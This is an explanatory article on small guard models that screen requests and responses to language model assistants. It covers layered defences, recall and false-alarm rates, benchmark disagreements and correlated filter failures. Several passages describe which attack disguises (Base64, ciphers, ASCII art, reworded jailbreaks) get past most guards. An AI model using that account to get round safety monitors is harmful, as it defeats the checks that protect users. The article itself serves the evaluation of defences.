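# Small guard models as an independent safety check on language model assistants

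## Guard models and the argument for placing them around an assistant

A guard model is a classifier that labels the text passing between a user and an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, as safe or unsafe, so that the surrounding software can block the unsafe text. Developers train the large language model behind an assistant to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, but it sometimes answers them anyway. Some users search for wordings that get past the training (jailbreaks), and an indirectly phrased question sometimes gets a harmful answer even when the user isn't trying to trick the assistant. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers therefore put a second, usually much smaller model around the assistant, hoping it will catch the harmful requests that the assistant fails to refuse.

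Placing guard models around an assistant is an example of what security engineers call defence in depth, which means using several imperfect barriers in case some of them fail. The principle is old and popular, but oddly unexamined for language models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A guard model's value depends on how much harmful text it stops that the assistant would have let out, and on how many harmless requests it blocks.

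### How a request passes through the stack

The assistant and the filters around it make up a stack. Suppose a user asks for an email that imitates a bank and talks the reader into giving up a password. At the input check, a guard model reads the request before the assistant does. If the guard flags it, the software sends back a stock refusal and the assistant never sees the request. Some stacks respond more mildly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes one that sent blocked biology questions to a less capable model.

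If the guard passes the request, the assistant either refuses or writes the email. If it writes the email, a guard performs the output check by reading the response, often alongside the request, and the software either delivers the email or replaces it with a refusal. The guard has more evidence at this stage, since a finished phishing email is easier to recognize than a vague request for one.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such filters, also lists checks that run between these two points, while the assistant is still working. One such check uses an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations (the numbers its network computes on the way to an answer) instead of the text. OpenAI serves two versions of GPT-5.6 with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer during generation. A system may use one of these checks or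 all of them.

A harmful answer reaches the user only if every layer fails. Wang and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the assistant produces harmful content. A false alarm needs only one layer to turn away a harmless request, so *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tracks the two kinds of error separately. As long as the layers do not interfere with one another, adding one can only reduce the number of harmful answers and can only increase the number of harmless requests that go unanswered.

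### Kinds of guard model

The most familiar kind of guard model is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on one narrow task. To make *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, a typical example, Meta trained an eight-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3.1 model on labelled requests and responses. The model writes only a verdict of safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, which of 14 categories of harm the text falls under. To get a score, Meta takes the probability at the first token, the first chunk of text in the verdict, as the probability that the content is unsafe. The developer then picks a threshold, such as 0.5, and blocks requests that score above it.

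Encoders are smaller still. They are networks that turn a text into a list of numbers but cannot write. A final layer converts those numbers into a score, which the guard compares with the threshold to classify the text. Meta's PromptGuard is one example. Wang and colleagues describe it as a pre-trained classifier that Meta fine-tuned to assess requests.

A traditional classifier learns from labeled examples but is not given the safety policy behind the labels, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. It has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, and it must be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI's alternative, gpt-oss-safeguard, is a reasoning model fine-tuned for safety classification without being tied to one policy. It takes a written policy and the content to check, then reasons before giving a verdict, so a developer can change the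 policy without retraining the model. However, it is hard to call this model small. The larger version has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, and OpenAI offers a version with 21 billion for users who need faster verdicts. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

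Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the company's classifiers as a mix of prompted and fine-tuned Claude models, several of which can run at once, each detecting a different type of violation.

Guards are small because they run on every message, and nearly every message is harmless. Wang and colleagues measure a guard's overhead as added response time and added GPU memory. An input check that has to finish before the assistant starts makes every user wait. In 2025 OpenAI reported that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some of its launches. To limit the overhead, it uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model examines, and sometimes runs that model in the background while the conversation continues. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic cut the overhead of its own system from 23.7% of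 compute to about 1%, partly by first screening the traffic with a probe that needs little compute.

A small guard model is less expensive to run, but it will usually know less than the assistant it checks. Meta warns that some of its harm categories, such as defamation and elections, may require up-to-date factual knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where those harms matter most.

### Recall, false positives and the threshold

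Suppose a developer tests a guard model on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, with these (invented) results:

| | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, here 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

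These figures describe one filter, but users deal with the whole stack. They notice its false-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that any layer refuses. Suppose the assistant itself refuses 30 of the 1,000 harmless requests, including 5 of the 20 that the guard blocks. The stack then refuses 45 harmless requests, a false-refusal rate of 4.5%.

Lowering a guard's threshold makes it catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones. Recall means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, since a guard that flags everything has perfect recall. Researchers usually fix the false-positive rate first and then compare recall. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) sets every guard to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

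Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms in a busy service. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a guard with that rate and 90% recall will flag 900 harmful messages out of a million, along with 9,990 harmless ones. Setting the threshold therefore requires judging whether missed harmful messages or false alarms do more damage. For the model Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of benign and low-risk requests that its classifiers block so that it can be more certain about the requests they let through.

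### The argument from multiplication

The guard from the table can be placed around an assistant that wrongly answers 10 of the same 100 harmful requests. The guard misses one in ten harmful requests overall. If it also misses one in ten of those the assistant answers, one harmful answer gets out. Each layer alone misses 10%, and the two together miss 1%. On the same assumption, a third layer of the same quality would reduce that to 0.1%. In general, the joint miss rate, the share of harmful items that every layer lets through, would be the product of the separate miss rates.

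Yang multiplies the miss rates of two filters in a stack that checks the actions of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to operate other software. A set of fixed rules misses 13.4% of the actions it should block and a language model acting as judge misses 10.5%, so the predicted joint miss rate is about 1.4%. The appeal of this approach is that two or three mediocre filters could replace an excellent one.

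The multiplication is valid if four things are true:

1. The guard's published recall also holds on the requests that the assistant wrongly answers.
2. The two layers' errors are independent: knowing that one layer missed a request says nothing about whether the other did.
3. Each layer behaves in the stack as it did when tested alone.
4. Users do not adapt their requests to the filters.

The joint miss rate always equals the share of harmful requests that the assistant answers, times the share of those requests that the guard misses. Multiplying published figures replaces the second number with the guard's miss rate on harmful requests in general, which can be badly wrong. The table in the example doesn't show how many of the guard's 10 misses are also among the assistant's 10 wrong answers. If all of them are, the stack misses 10% of harmful requests and the guard adds only false alarms,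 but if none are, the stack misses nothing.

Karne objects that ordinary testing gives a guard credit for catching requests that the assistant would have refused anyway. These catches count towards recall but add nothing to safety. In the example, a guard could reach 90% recall by flagging only the 90 requests that the assistant already refuses. Premises 1 and 2 are equivalent when both refer to the same fixed set of requests. They differ in practice because the published figure comes from a benchmark (about 94% for English requests, in Meta's own evaluation of Llama Guard 3), and the requests that get past a particular assistant may be harder than the ones in the benchmark.

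Independence is the premise that people most often state outright. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) recommends stacking guardrails because their mistakes "are likely to be uncorrelated". Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, object that such recommendations rest on how different the mechanisms look, and that nobody had estimated whether they fail on different inputs. Some designers are more careful. *SAGE* (2026), a formal framework for layered guardrails, allows the product of the layers' miss rates as a bound on joint misses only where the misses are mutually independent. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, uses multiplication to calculate an attack success rate of 0.045%, labels that the idealized best case, and then calculates higher rates for layers that tend to fail together.

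Premise 3 deserves more attention than it gets. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the formula describes layers that all examine the same input, while a deployed stack runs its layers one after another. A layer that rewrites the request, or adds a warning in front of it, changes the next layer's input. A plain guard model only blocks or passes requests, so it doesn't alter their text, but it does change which ones reach the next layer. An output check in a full stack receives only answers to requests that the input check passed and the assistant didn't refuse, and those answers may well be harder to judge than the responses in its test set.

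As for premise 4, a user who is refused learns that the wording failed and can try another. Determined attackers also tune their requests against the filters themselves. Drawing on older research on combined classifiers, Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that an attacker who targets a property shared by all the members can defeat the whole combination with no more effort than defeating one.

Developers seldom explicitly multiply the failure rates of their safety layers, but some of their claims depend on something close to it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that no single safety mechanism is a perfect defence but that the combination makes the model "very difficult to misuse". OpenAI, which says "we believe in defense in depth", argues in its account of GPT-5.6 that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and that an attacker who completes one step will still run into other safeguards.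 Both claims require that whatever defeats one layer does not usually defeat the rest, though neither requires perfect independence.

### The argument that needs no independence

A much weaker but much safer argument for guard models is that a second layer helps whenever it catches anything the first lets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed state that if the first layer lets through a share *p* of harmful requests, and the second misses a share *q* of those same requests, the second layer lowers the overall miss rate by *p* × (1 − *q*). The gain is positive unless *q* is 1, meaning the second layer misses everything the first missed. Errors that tend to coincide reduce the gain but don't eliminate it.

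Suppose the guard in the example catches only 3 of the 10 harmful requests that the assistant wrongly answers. The joint miss rate then falls from 10% to 7%, which is an improvement but still far above the 1% obtained by multiplying the two miss rates. The guard also wrongly flags 20 of every 1,000 harmless requests. The assistant already refused 5 of these, so the guard adds 15 new refusals. A developer has to ask whether the drop in harmful answers justifies these refusals, and whether another change that added as many, such as making the assistant more cautious or lowering the threshold on an existing filter, would prevent more harmful answers.

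Meta makes this argument for Llama Guard 3 in measured terms, saying that adding the guard "will likely improve the safety of your system" but may also increase refusals of benign requests. Anthropic accepted a larger tradeoff of the same kind when it released Fable 5. It expected its biology classifiers to block many legitimate questions and frustrate the biologists who asked them, but went ahead because misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

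## Recall and false alarms of guard models tested alone

The argument from multiplication relies on a guard's published recall, which varies widely between tests. In comparisons from 2026, the best guards catch about 95% of plainly harmful requests and flag almost no harmless ones. On messier text, guards from the same families miss more, or flag a large share of the harmless items. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught only a quarter of the unsafe text in one comparison but scored within five points of the best guards in two others. These tests all run the guard without an assistant, so Karne's objection about catches that add nothing to safety applies to them all.

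### Plainly harmful requests and messier text

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 English texts, 43,393 of them unsafe. They ranked the guards by recall because they considered missing harmful content worse than flagging harmless content. Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard ranked first, catching 84.0% of the unsafe texts. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron guard caught 77.3%. Larger guards did not generally do better. The 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 caught 33.3%, and the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard caught 24.9%.

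The ranking leaves out each guard's false-positive rate, the share of safe texts it flagged. For the Qwen guard, the published recall and precision (the share of flagged items that really are unsafe) imply a rate of about 46%, which is too high for any chatbot to use. Much of this is due to how Harsh and colleagues scored the guard's three verdicts (safe, controversial and unsafe). They counted "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe lowers recall to 46.8% and the false-positive rate to about 7%, and the guard drops from first place to tenth.

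This second reading also makes the comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard fairer, because both guards then have a false-positive rate of about 7%. At that rate, the Qwen guard caught 47% of the unsafe texts and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%. The gap is still large, but much smaller than the one between the headline figures of 84% and 25%.

A very different picture comes from Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, who tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Some were guards, and others were general-purpose language models that the researchers simply asked to classify text. Their set of requests has 1,100 harmful items in 11 categories and 300 harmless ones. Two of the authors approved every item, and they left out borderline cases on purpose. The leading systems did very well:

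| System | Type | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | guard | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | general model | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8 billion | guard | 93.1% | under 1% |
| Ministral, 3 billion | general model | 92.9% | 1.7% |
| PolyGuard | guard | 92.9% | under 1% |

Waibl and colleagues found no significant difference in recall between the best guards and the best general models, but the typical guard was about five times faster. An earlier study in the same series, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, had found specialized systems significantly worse than recent general models. Guards may have caught up since then, but the test set and the systems tested also changed.

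The 0.0% false-positive rate in the table means that the guard flagged none of 300 harmless requests. A guard with a true rate of 1% would do the same about one time in twenty, so the test can't distinguish an excellent guard from one that would raise thousands of false alarms a day in a busy service.

Both studies counted Qwen's "controversial" verdict as harmful, yet one found a false-positive rate of 46% and the other found no false positives. The studies tested models of different sizes, but the difference in their harmless items probably matters more. Waibl and colleagues used unambiguous everyday requests. The ICLR workshop benchmark took all its safe texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text, and counted them as safe because an automated tool gave them a toxicity score of 0.5 or less. Many unpleasant sentences score just below that threshold. Real users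 send chatbots both kinds of text, and neither benchmark tries to reproduce the proportions.

### Responses, reasoning and disguised text

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that guards that read the assistant's response made more mistakes than guards that read only the request, despite having more evidence. The researchers gave 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese to four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Two of the four had been edited to stop refusing. Three larger language models then labelled each prompt, reasoning trace and final response as safe or unsafe by majority vote, and human annotators handled cases where the models could not point to evidence in the text.

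The 18 guards had an average F1 (a score out of 100 that combines recall and precision) of 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on final responses and 66.3 on reasoning traces. The best guard for prompts, the larger PolyGuard, missed 9.6% of the unsafe ones and flagged 9.1% of the safe ones. The best guard for responses, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, missed 10.6% of the unsafe ones and flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. On reasoning traces, it missed 13.7% and flagged 15.8%. In Meta's own evaluation of its Llama Guard 3, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of about 94 for classifying English responses, but in this test it scored only 64.7 on the final responses to English prompts.

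The evidence on how well guard models judge responses is mixed, however. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, the leading systems caught 94% to 96% of harmful responses, about the same share as for harmful requests. An uncensored model wrote those responses, and a second model then paraphrased them, which often removed their hedging. The responses that Wu and colleagues collected include refusals and partial answers, which are harder to judge and closer to what an output check would receive.

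Most guards fail on encoded prompts. Wu and colleagues separately scored prompts that attackers had disguised with a cipher or with Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. PolyGuard's F1 on prompts fell from 91.2 to 4.6, and that of WildGuard, a guard from the research institute Ai2, fell from 86.4 to zero. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen guard scored 43.5, about half its usual score, and no guard scored above 55. Some of these scores probably overstate how well the guards detect encoded attacks. The two sizes of ShieldGemma, Google's guard, have identical F1 scores on encoded prompts, reasoning and responses, as one would expect if both flagged everything.

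Some developers sell separate detectors for jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues tested these on harmful and harmless requests in the same set of disguises. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. All the dedicated jailbreak detectors flagged more than 25% of the disguised harmless requests, with a median of 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for general models. The detectors seem to react to the disguise rather than the request inside it. This may be acceptable for some services, since ordinary users rarely put a harmless question inside a fake system command and a developer may be willing to block anyone who does.

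Nearly every system did poorly on harmful requests disguised as ASCII art, large letters built out of keyboard characters. The median system caught 11.6% of them. Two detectors did catch them, but they also flagged most of the harmless ASCII art. Guards did better at detecting prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that an assistant will read. A small detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of these attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, well ahead of every general model.

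### Why the same guard does well on one test and badly on another

The clearest case is the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, a report from the chip company Exstill, compared it with four other public or in-house guards and a smaller version of one of them, using 21 public benchmarks. Its scores there look nothing like its result in the ICLR workshop paper:

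| Tested by | Text | F1 of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh and colleagues | prompts, mostly from RealToxicityPrompts | 38.0 |
| Manohararajah and Thangarasa | user prompts from ToxicChat | 74.0 |
| OpenAI | user prompts from ToxicChat | 79.9 |
| Manohararajah and Thangarasa | English responses, average of seven benchmarks | 80.8 |
| Wu and colleagues | final responses | 81.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | prompts | 87.0 |

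The labels in a benchmark follow a different policy from the one a guard enforces. RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the unsafe items in the ICLR workshop benchmark, and its labels come from toxicity scores, so a rude sentence can count as unsafe even if it could not help anyone do harm. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 61% of the items about suicide and self-harm but only 9% of the profanity. Its verdicts depend on the policy that the tester writes for it, and the policy in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* has no rule against profanity and expressly permits sensitive topics in fiction, news and education. A guard that applied such a policy perfectly would still fail much of a toxicity benchmark.

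In tests by Harsh and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 missed 88% of profanity, while EthicalEye, an encoder with 270 million parameters, caught 92%. A difference in policy explains this better than reliance on keywords. They suggest that guards with low recall, such as Llama Guard 4, may rely on keywords and so miss harm that is only implied, but profanity is the easiest kind of text to catch with keywords. But policy doesn't explain why ShieldGemma caught only 17% of harassment, which is one of the four categories it is meant to detect.

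Labels based on a toxicity score also depend on the cut-off the tester chooses. Harsh and colleagues tried several. At 0.3, 91% of their samples counted as unsafe, and at 0.7 only 25% did. The Qwen guard's recall rose from 71% to 92% between those two cut-offs, although its verdicts stayed the same.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu put seven other benchmarks into a common format and listed what counts as a reason to flag in each. One contains descriptions of immoral actions, another has statements about social groups that people rated for toxicity, and a third pairs dangerous prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The four guards in the study raised fewer false alarms than the general models, but several missed more when the content fell outside the categories their developers had documented.

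The wording of the instructions can change the result even on the same data. OpenAI and Exstill each used their own policy text to test gpt-oss-safeguard on ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a public chatbot, and their F1 scores differ by six points. Waibl and colleagues tried three prompts on general models acting as guards. A longer prompt raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered that of GPT-5.2 from 93.9% to 86.1%.

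The threshold is another source of disagreement. Most comparisons use each guard's default verdict, and developers chose those defaults to strike different balances between misses and false alarms. Manohararajah and Thangarasa scored guards that have a "controversial" verdict in what they call best mode, counting "controversial" as safe or as unsafe on each benchmark, whichever gave the higher F1. Alibaba reports its own Qwen results this way. But a developer has to choose one reading before knowing the right answers, so best mode overstates what these guards would achieve in use. It also gives them an advantage over Llama Guard 4, whose only verdicts are safe and unsafe.

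Finally, test items may resemble a guard's training data. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes an activation probe trained partly on the official training sets of public safety benchmarks. This is normal practice and doesn't leak test questions, but each benchmark's training and test sets share sources and labelling rules, so a high score may not carry over to text from elsewhere. WildGuard has the same advantage when Artificial Analysis scores it on WildGuardTest, because Ai2 trained it on the companion set, WildGuardTrain.

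How much this inflates scores is hard to say. Alibaba trained a guard called Octopus on 200,000 examples from S-Eval, the collection from which Wu and colleagues drew all their unsafe prompts, yet it ranked only eleventh of 18 on prompts. The effect was measurable in another case. Waibl and colleagues used an uncensored Mistral model to write some of their harmful requests, and a small Mistral model topped their first run with 97% recall. After they paraphrased the 380 synthetic items with an unrelated model, its recall fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. They concluded that the small Mistral model had been picking up traces of the uncensored model's writing style.

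### Who runs the comparisons

A tester who chooses the policy text, the threshold and the data has a lot of influence over which guard scores best, so it helps to know who paid for each comparison and whose products it includes.

Waibl and colleagues have a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and report that none of them is a guardrail vendor. They criticize an older comparison, the AI Guardrails Index, because its publisher lists its own products at the top of most categories. Artificial Analysis made its comparison, which includes several NVIDIA guards, in partnership with NVIDIA, but describes the analysis as independent. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali work for the company Domyn and tested guards from other developers. Wu and colleagues are at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco. Their funding includes a gift from Google, whose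 ShieldGemma was among the weaker guards they tested.

Exstill has the most obvious stake in the results. It designs chips to run small models such as guards, and its comparison includes two guards of its own. However, a Qwen guard beats both on six of the seven English prompt benchmarks. Exstill's main claim for its larger guard is that it comes within a point of the strongest open guard on F1 while flagging fewer than half as many harmless prompts.

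### What F1 and AUROC leave out

Most of these comparisons rank guards by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + misses),

where "caught" is the number of harmful items that the guard flags. The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and the result depends on how many harmful items the tester put in the set.

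If a share *p* of the items are unsafe, a program that flags everything has an F1 of 2*p* / (1 + *p*). In the ICLR workshop benchmark, 54.7% of the items are unsafe, so flagging everything would score 70.7%. Eight of the 14 guards scored lower, so a ranking by F1 would put this program above them, even though nobody would prefer it to all eight.

The dependence on *p* also makes F1 a poor measure of how a guard will perform on live traffic. A guard with 84% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 91 on a test set that is half harmful. In a service where one request in a thousand is harmful, a guard with the same recall and false-positive rate has an F1 of 14, because false alarms far outnumber correct ones. This may partly explain why every guard in Exstill's comparison scores lower on ToxicChat, where only about 7% of prompts are toxic, than on WildGuardTest.

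Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model mostly misses harmful items or mostly flags harmless ones. Hu tested two general-purpose models as moderators on data split evenly between harmful and harmless items. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, for an accuracy of 54%. OLMo 2 flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones, for an accuracy of 68%.

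AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random harmful item gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A perfect guard has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. But a busy service can only use thresholds with a false-positive rate of perhaps 1% or less, which cover a hundredth of the plot's width. A guard could catch nothing up to a false-positive rate of 1%, catch everything beyond it, and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

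Guards with similar average scores can therefore perform very differently, as Na (2026) found in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*. Na trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters, on the same 127,465 examples used to train GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Over 13 test sets, the average F1 was 82.9 for LeanGuard and 82.1 for the billion-parameter GuardReasoner. When Na set the threshold so that each type of guard flagged 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

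Na's explanation is that the reasoning guard, after writing an argument for its verdict, nearly always assigns a probability close to 0 or 1. A harmless item that it wrongly flags therefore gets almost the same score as a dangerous one, and no threshold can separate them. Rescaling the scores wouldn't help, because recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on how the guard ranks the items.

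The reasoning seems to have done little for the verdicts either. When Na had the guard reason again from scratch, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. One Llama model had an F1 score of 81.4 whether it was trained with or without written reasoning. LeanGuard also needs roughly a hundredth of the computation. These results call for caution because LeanGuard is Na's own model and Na took the reasoning guard's score from the probability of its verdict word. A finer-grained scoring method might narrow the gap.

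Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the most useful of these measures for a developer, but it needs a lot of harmless data. At a 1% false-positive rate, the guard would flag only three of the 300 harmless requests in *BELLS-O*, too few to set a threshold reliably. With Karne's 10,000 requests from real conversations, it would flag 100. The harmless data should also resemble the traffic the guard will receive, or the threshold will produce a different false-positive rate in service.

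### A million requests

If 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, a guard with 84% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 840 of them and flags 9,990 harmless ones. Only about one in 13 flagged requests is harmful, so if a developer paid people to review every flag, they would mostly be reading harmless requests.

That pair of figures is hypothetical. The 84% is the recall of the Qwen guard in the ICLR workshop benchmark, where its false-positive rate was 46%. Applying rates that researchers actually measured together gives a wide range of outcomes:

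| Guard and test | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful requests caught, of 1,000 | Harmless requests flagged, of 999,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical guard | 84% | 1% | 840 | 9,990 |
| Qwen guard, 4 billion, "controversial" counted as unsafe (Harsh and colleagues) | 84.0% | 46% | 840 | about 460,000 |
| Same guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 7% | 468 | about 69,000 |
| PolyGuard, larger version, on prompts (Wu and colleagues) | 90.4% | 9.1% | 904 | about 91,000 |
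| LeanGuard (Na) | 44.8% | 1% | 448 | 9,990 |
| Reasoning guard (Na) | 10.1% | 1% | 101 | 9,990 |
| Qwen guard, 8 billion, on requests (Waibl and colleagues) | 94.9% | 0 of 300 | 949 | 0, or possibly as many as 10,000 |

The rows come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the guards, but they show how much a developer would be guessing about a guard's performance. A developer who read only the last row would expect a nearly perfect filter. One who relied on LeanGuard's row would expect the filter to miss more than half of the harmful requests, with a number of false alarms that the last row's results don't rule out.

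Figures for the classifiers that large developers run in their own products are harder to compare. In OpenAI's tests, its internal Safety Reasoner had an F1 of 81.3 on ToxicChat, slightly above gpt-oss-safeguard. On a harder internal test, which requires the right verdict under several policies at once, the Safety Reasoner scored 52.2% and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard 43.6%. Neither measure shows how many harmful messages the system would miss at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

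Anthropic's best-known result is for a whole system. Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that the company tested Claude with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, and its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals on live traffic rose by less than half a percentage point. They also cite prompt injection results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. With the model's safeguards on and fifteen attempts allowed per scenario, an estimated 8.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two results are for different assistants, so the improvement can't be credited to the classifiers alone.

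## What it means for two filters to fail independently

The argument from multiplication assumes that two filters fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses too. An assistant counts as a filter here, and it misses a harmful request when it answers it. Suppose filters A and B check the same 1,000 harmful requests and each misses 100. If they fail independently, B misses about 10 of the 100 requests that got past A, the same 10% that it misses among the other 900. If B misses 49 of those 100, the filters don't fail independently.

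Both filters must receive the same requests for this comparison to be meaningful. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the obvious experiment with an attacker breaks this condition. The attacker takes a harmful goal, such as getting bomb-making instructions, and rewords the request until it gets past filter A, then starts again with filter B. Correlating the results shows whether the same goals can be reached past both filters, but not whether any single prompt gets past both. A fluent prompt may pass a gibberish filter and still be flagged as dangerous by a guard model that classifies requests by meaning, so an attacker could get past each filter separately on every goal without finding a prompt that gets past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work confused passing both filters on the same goal with passing both using the same prompt.

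### The joint miss rate and the error correlation

If filter A misses a share p₁ of the harmful requests and filter B misses a share p₂, then

joint miss rate = p₁·p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

The error correlation φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns of numbers, one for each filter, with a 1 for every request the filter missed and a 0 for every request it caught. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The covariance is the joint miss rate minus p₁·p₂, and each column's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is that filter's miss rate. Rearranging gives the formula, which is therefore exact for any two filters that judge the same requests.

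For two filters that each miss 10%, the square root comes to 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ:

| φ | Joint miss rate | B's recall on the requests A missed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 51% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A φ of 0.43 is realistic, since Yang measured that median between pairs of language models judging the same actions by AI agents. It makes the joint miss rate almost five times the product of the two filters' miss rates. A guard with a published recall of 90% would catch only about half of the harmful requests that the other filter let through. That would still halve the number of harmful answers, so the guard might well be worth having.

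φ is hard to compare between pairs of filters, because it can reach 1 only if both have the same miss rate. Suppose A misses 10% of harmful requests, B misses 40%, and everything that gets past A also gets past B. Adding B then stops nothing. But φ is only 0.41, because B also misses many requests that A catches, and those disagreements pull the correlation down. If p₁ is the smaller miss rate, the highest possible value is

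φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))).

A φ of 0.41 can mean that the second filter catches nothing the first one misses or, if both miss rates are 10%, that it catches about half of what the first one misses. Yang therefore reports both φ and φ divided by its maximum.

Yang also converts joint miss rates into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. This is the number of independent filters, all with the stack's average miss rate, that would produce the joint miss rate actually observed:

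number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the filters' miss rates, or √(p₁·p₂) for two filters. Two independent filters count as 2. In the example with φ = 0.43, the result is ln(0.049) / ln(0.1), or about 1.3, so a developer who installed two filters has the equivalent of 1.3.

A stack can't miss more than its best filter misses, so the number of layers has a floor of ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g). The floor is 1 if the miss rates are equal and rises as they move apart. For the filters that miss 10% and 40%, g is 20% and the floor is 1.43. That pair scores 1.43 even though B adds nothing, which is higher than the score of 1.3 for the pair in which both filters are useful. Yang therefore reports the floor with every result and rescales the number so that complete overlap is 0 and independence is 1. On one set of agent actions, where a rule-based filter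 missed about half of what it should have blocked, the floor was between 1.54 and 1.73.

The number of layers also deliberately leaves out accuracy. Two filters that miss exactly the same 1% of harmful requests count as one layer, and two independent filters that each miss 10% count as two, but both pairs let through 1% of harmful requests. A developer choosing between stacks should compare their joint miss rates. φ and the number of layers help explain why that rate is higher than expected.

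### Programs written by different people

Software engineers argued about independence decades before guard models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and accepts the majority answer. Supporters assumed that teams working separately would make different mistakes. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310.

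The classic test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only if it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases and compared the outputs with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

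Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right output more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened only about 130 times. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

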